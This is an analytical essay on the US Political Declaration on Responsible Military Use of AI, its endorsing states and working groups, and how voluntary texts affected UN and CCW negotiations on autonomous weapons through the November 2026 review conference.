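For more than eight months, the declaration had no publicly announced supporters besides the United States. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, published on 30 October 2023, reports that no endorsing states had been announced. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group in London. Kahn counts 31 countries in that group, while Steene and Jenks count 32, probably because they include the United States. On 13 November, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 endorsing states besides the United States.

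A week later, Vergun gave another count of endorsing states in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, written for the Pentagon's news service. Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024) gives the count just before the endorsing states first met in March 2024. *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), published by CISSM, the University of Maryland centre that co-hosted the meeting, gives the count at the end of it.

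| Date | States, counting the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | 1 | *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* |
| 1 November 2023 | 32 | Steene and Jenks |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | U.S. State Department |
| Later in November 2023 | 47 | Vergun |
| 21 January 2024 | 49 | Kahn |
| Mid-March 2024 | 53 | Breaking Defense |
| 20 March 2024 | 54 | CISSM |
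| 5 September 2024 | 54 | Just Security |
| End of December 2024 | 58 | Palayer and Bruun |

Of the 46 states on the November 2023 list of endorsers, 29 belonged to NATO and 36 were European, counting Turkey, Cyprus, Armenia and Georgia. Four were African (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco). None were Latin American or Caribbean, though the Dominican Republic joined later. Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine also joined between November and March. Norway, a close American ally, had still not endorsed the declaration in March 2024, as Depp noted. A State Department official was only partly right to tell Breaking Defense that month that this was not "a US-NATO 'usual suspects' list".

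China, Russia, India and Israel are absent from the November list. In March 2024, Breaking Defense still counted China, Russia and India among the absentees, along with Iran and North Korea, and Depp added Israel and Pakistan. China's absence is the most revealing because it had endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague. Austria endorsed the Declaration but not the Call.

### What Just Security's authors thought of it

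In their 2024 preview for Just Security, Vestner and Cleobury described the Declaration as more concrete and operational than the Call to Action. The texts support this, since the Declaration lists steps a military can take, such as testing, training and keeping documentation that its staff can audit. They thought the two processes complemented each other. The summits brought in companies and campaigners, while the Declaration gave officials a closed forum where they could speak more openly than at the UN.

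Rosen wanted the United States to persuade more countries to endorse the Declaration, above all Israel. She told the Just Security podcast in September 2024 that Israel was one of the few states using AI tools in battle and that it had endorsed neither the Declaration nor the summit documents. She argued that the United States had leverage over Israel as an ally and should use it. Her focus on Israel makes sense, since principles for military AI matter most where armies are using it. But the example of the targeting program suggests that endorsement alone might have changed little, because Israel could have declared its existing reviews appropriate and shown them to nobody. The better argument for her proposal is that endorsement would have given allies an agreed text to cite when they asked Israel questions in private.

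Just Security seems to have published little else about the Declaration beyond these remarks and treaty advocates' criticism of the February draft. Its catalogue of AI articles, which runs to November 2026, lists none devoted to the November 2023 revision. But the catalogue omits some articles, including Vestner and François-Blouin's on the Hague summit, so there may be one it doesn't list. Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), a round-up of expert opinion published that same month, covered President Biden's executive order on AI and a related budget office memo. Depp had written about AI safety for Just Security in June 2023, but both he and Kahn published their analyses of the revised Declaration in Lawfare.

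### The plenary and the working groups

The endorsing states met for the first time on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. CISSM counted 161 representatives from 60 countries, some attending online. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that 46 of those countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were applying the principles, and Pentagon staff demonstrated an online toolkit for checking AI projects against them.

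The meeting set up three working groups, which between them covered every measure except the general one in paragraph A:

- **Assurance**, led by the United States and Bahrain, took the technical measures: defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I and J).
- **Accountability**, led by Canada and Portugal, dealt with care, documentation and training (E, F and G).
- **Oversight**, led by Austria, dealt with legal reviews, senior officials and bias (B, C and D).

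The groups were to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025. They were the most promising part of the process, because officials who compared their testing methods might in time have agreed on what "appropriate" means for a particular kind of system. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the Declaration should not be "just a piece of paper". But the process depended heavily on the US government, and a new administration took office in January 2025.

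### The American reversal

Vestner and Cleobury reported in their 2026 preview for Just Security that the process stopped with the change of administration in 2025. The United States did not have to renounce the Declaration, which has no withdrawal procedure. A government that loses interest can stop convening meetings.

The new position became public that autumn, when the United States voted against the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI in the General Assembly's First Committee. It had supported a similar text in 2024. Vestner and Cleobury date the vote to October 2025, but the Arms Control Association gives 6 November. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the resolution. The full Assembly later adopted it by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

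In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation warned that the resolution, which arranged three days of talks, could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology and American troops. The delegation also boasted that the American military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI, and it welcomed engagement outside the UN with other nations. The administration had let the Declaration lapse, although it rested on those same policies and was that kind of engagement.

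The United States also voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI, as did France and the United Kingdom. All three had promised such control, so the vote doesn't show that the United States had given up the principle.

The Pentagon's own policy changed a few weeks later. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy. Defense One (2026) quotes its section on responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'". The strategy also requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. That language allows any use that is legal, whereas the Declaration also asked armies for care, training and testing.

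A new Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Declaration drew on the 2020 ethical principles and the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09. Both are departmental policy, so the board could apparently waive them too. The directive was still in force in June 2026.

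## Did the voluntary texts help or hinder a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Just Security's authors disagreed most sharply about how voluntary principles would affect the chances of a treaty. Docherty and Wareham, writing less than three weeks after the Hague summit, thought they would hinder one, while Vestner and his co-authors thought the summits might help.

### Docherty and Wareham's case

The Just Security article begins with a conference on autonomous weapons that Costa Rica's government and a local organisation, FUNPADEM, held in San José on 23 and 24 February 2023. It was the first meeting of Latin American and Caribbean governments on the subject, and the United States, the Netherlands and Russia sent observers. The conference adopted the Belén Communiqué, which calls for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. The signatories wanted to keep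 meaningful human control over weapons, both to prevent war from becoming more dehumanised and to ensure that people and states remained accountable. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 125 states, had promoted a treaty before, but no regional meeting had done so.

Docherty and Wareham contrasted the communiqué with the two texts from The Hague. They objected that the Dutch and American documents accept the continued development and purchase of autonomous weapons as long as these comply with existing law and ethical principles. Stop Killer Robots, which they quote, had found "vague and incoherent visions on the responsible use of military AI" in both texts. Docherty and Wareham argued that voluntary measures appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to look as if they are "doing something", and that these two texts could even encourage more investment in the weapons.

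Docherty and Wareham also wanted to move the negotiations out of the CCW's expert group, which they thought would never produce a credible result because of the consensus rule. They suggested either an independent process, like those that led to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, or one that starts in the UN General Assembly, like the one that led to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. States can vote in such processes, and the two writers pointed out that like-minded governments have negotiated strong treaties this way in 15 months or less.

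Their reading of the Hague texts is mostly right, since neither rules out a weapon that selects its own targets. But they describe the Declaration as a proposal about weapons systems, when it covers every military use of AI. That makes it look more like a rival to a weapons treaty than it was. They give no evidence for the claim about investment, which is hard to test because nobody knows what armies would have spent otherwise. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 at least suggests that a government can speed up military AI without using voluntary principles to deflect criticism.

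### The case for the summits

Vestner and François-Blouin left this argument unchallenged in their own Just Security article, published a week later. They treated it as an open question whether states that wanted a ban would see REAIM as a help or a threat. They also reported that the expert group's lack of progress had raised the question of moving to a forum without the consensus rule.

They and Cleobury valued the summits' breadth compared with the CCW, since states could also discuss AI in nuclear command and programs that suggest targets. The 2024 preview for Just Security adds that REAIM could serve as a "uniting forum" for states that disagreed about regulation, and that its ideas would probably inform the General Assembly's work. For example, expert panels in Seoul might suggest how to regulate autonomous weapons that a treaty did not ban, and the Assembly could then adopt binding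 rules.

The State Department made a similar argument for the Declaration. It said the text built on the expert group's 2019 guiding principles and extended them from autonomous weapons to military AI in general. The Declaration is also explicitly without prejudice to talks elsewhere. That wording protects a government's negotiating position, but the government can still cite the Declaration as proof that it is already acting, as Docherty and Wareham feared.

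### Is existing law enough?

Much of this dispute is about whether existing law is enough. Docherty and Wareham wrote that humanitarian and human rights law "badly need an update" because they were designed for humans and not machines. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). In November the United States argued in a working paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents.

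Both sides accept that existing law applies, but they disagree about whether it is specific enough. Suppose an army sends a drone over a village to find armed men and attack anyone who matches its sensor profile. The law requires the army to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. It doesn't specify how long the drone may search or whether a person must confirm the match. One government's lawyers might conclude that the attack is illegal because the commander can't predict whom the drone will hit, while another's might approve it after good test results. Austria told the September meeting that it wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations."

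Some governments favour a two-tier approach, under which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. France and Germany had publicly backed it by September 2024, as Vestner and Cleobury reported, while Japan, India, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States still opposed any new binding instrument.

Campaigners want a broader ban, covering all systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and all systems that target people. The drone over the village would then be illegal however accurate it was. In the version Vestner and Cleobury describe, its legality would depend on whether the army could use it in compliance with humanitarian law. Regulation could subject the weapons that remained legal to limits that armies have often observed anyway. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that autonomous weapons have existed for years,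 but with restrictions on their targets, area and time of operation.

A government's view of the law does not determine whether it endorses voluntary texts. Russia, which considers existing law sufficient, has endorsed neither the summit documents nor the Declaration, while Austria endorsed the Declaration even though it wants new law.

### Did the voluntary texts displace the treaty effort?

The treaty effort gained ground in 2023, after the Hague summit. If the voluntary texts had hindered it, support for binding rules should have weakened, particularly among the states that endorsed them. The CCW's members met from 15 to 17 November, two days after the State Department published its list of the Declaration's endorsers, and gave the expert group a stronger mandate. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the new task, to "formulate,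 by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This required the group to draft something, but the instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary document, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept the wording.

The General Assembly then adopted Austria's resolution 78/241 with 152 votes in favour. The resolution put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's agenda for the first time and invited governments and others to send their views to the Secretary-General. In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna, *Humanity at the Crossroads*, and 36 states endorsed its call for prohibitions and regulations. Vestner and Cleobury misdate the conference and so present the resolution as a follow-up to it, but the resolution came first. On 2 December 2024 the Assembly arranged informal talks on autonomous weapons in New York for the following year,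 as Klare (2024) describes in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

Several states backed both the voluntary Declaration and a treaty. The Dominican Republic joined its neighbours in the Belén Communiqué and later endorsed the Declaration. Austria led one of the Declaration's working groups while it campaigned for a treaty. Ireland and New Zealand also endorsed the Declaration. In November 2026 they joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and Panama in proposing a mandate to negotiate binding rules within a year.

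| | Favoured binding rules | Opposed a new binding instrument in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the Call to Action or the Declaration | Austria, Dominican Republic, Ireland, New Zealand | Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| Endorsed neither | Brazil, South Africa | India, Russia |

The table has examples in all four cells, so a state can clearly endorse the voluntary texts and also support a treaty. But the table can't show whether endorsement affected states' positions on a treaty, because nobody can observe how hard Austria would have pushed, or how Japan would have negotiated, without the Hague texts. Committed supporters like Austria are also the states least likely to be distracted from a treaty. If the voluntary texts weakened support for one, they probably did so among undecided governments, which might have endorsed a declaration and then felt that they had done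 enough.

Japan comes closest to the behaviour Docherty and Wareham described. It endorsed the Call to Action, and in May 2024, according to 日本時事新聞, it told the UN that future work should produce effective rules rather than legally binding ones. But another reason for Japan's position was that it wanted rules that the states with the most advanced technology would join. Docherty and Wareham themselves write that India, Russia and the United States had consistently resisted a treaty in talks that began in 2014. These governments already opposed a treaty before the Hague texts, and the article names no state that changed its position because of them.

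### Two tracks at the United Nations

The summits fed into UN work, as Vestner and Cleobury expected. The Dutch and South Korean resolution of 2024 asked governments for their views on military AI, and the 2025 resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. This UN work covers much more than weapons, but so far it has produced only consultations.

The voluntary texts might have taken time and attention from the talks on autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, policymakers have paid increasing attention to military AI since 2023, both at the summits and at the UN. But the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met for ten days in each year from 2024 to 2026. Its chairman, Robert in den Bosch, came from the Netherlands, which had started REAIM. He gave the group a draft in 2024 and revised it with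 the delegations. By September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states that supported negotiating. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its description of autonomous weapons is close to the Pentagon's and excludes systems where the people planning and carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing. The report asks states to keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of use, and ensure, where feasible, that the weapons can be stopped. It also asks states to guard against biased data and automation bias.

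Some of this resembles the Declaration, which also deals with automation bias and ways to switch a system off. The resemblance may mean that responsible AI influenced the Geneva text, although diplomats could have taken the same ideas from elsewhere. But Human Rights Watch reports that the final version lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Three of those words are in NATO's principles of responsible use, and the Pentagon's own list includes "traceable" and "reliable". Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but does not say who wanted each cut. If the American delegation accepted the removal of its own military's principles from a draft instrument, the US voluntary commitments were doing little to help bring about binding ones.

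### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's members held their review conference in Geneva from 16 November. Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a mandate to negotiate a protocol (a binding addition to the convention) by 2028. The United States wanted a voluntary document and a five-year timetable, arguing that governments could revise such a document more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification.

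| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision | Document whose legal status is open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

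Løvold describes how the majority's text became weaker. On Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Overnight from Friday to Saturday, the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the draft contained neither. The expert group will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold sides with treaty supporters and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the wording of the outcome is consistent with his account.

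The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Still, the decision goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group only had to collect elements for a document. The group must now write the document, and its 2028 report must recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that activists criticised the military powers, particularly Russia and the United States.

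It is hard to blame the voluntary texts for the result, because Russia had never endorsed one and the United States had already let its Declaration lapse. But the American proposal supports one part of Docherty and Wareham's argument, that governments opposed to new law find non-binding documents attractive.

### Which forum could deliver a treaty?

The November conference strongly supports what Docherty and Wareham wrote about the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week, but those states could not get the word "negotiate" into the decision. Russia said in September that discussing the weapons in other forums would be counterproductive, and the United Kingdom called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work.

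The advantage of staying in Geneva is that a text Russia and the United States accept might change what their armies do. Treaties that like-minded states adopt by vote bind only the states that join. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. 日本時事新聞 makes this argument for Japan, which would be bound by a protocol while some of its neighbours were not. Docherty and Wareham's article does not address this problem. But consensus doesn't solve it either, since each state still decides whether to join a CCW protocol. The protocol on blinding lasers has 111 parties, out of the convention's 128.

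A middle course may exist within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of parties to convene a conference to negotiate. But if the conference followed the CCW's usual practice, a single state could still block the result.

Vestner and Cleobury were closer to the campaigners on this question than on the value of the summits. They wrote in 2024 that preparations had been made for the General Assembly to take over if the expert group failed to agree on negotiations. The Assembly has the votes to do so. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. But the resolution sent the matter back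 to Geneva by calling on the CCW's own members to move to negotiations. The expert group will meet there again on 1 March 2027.
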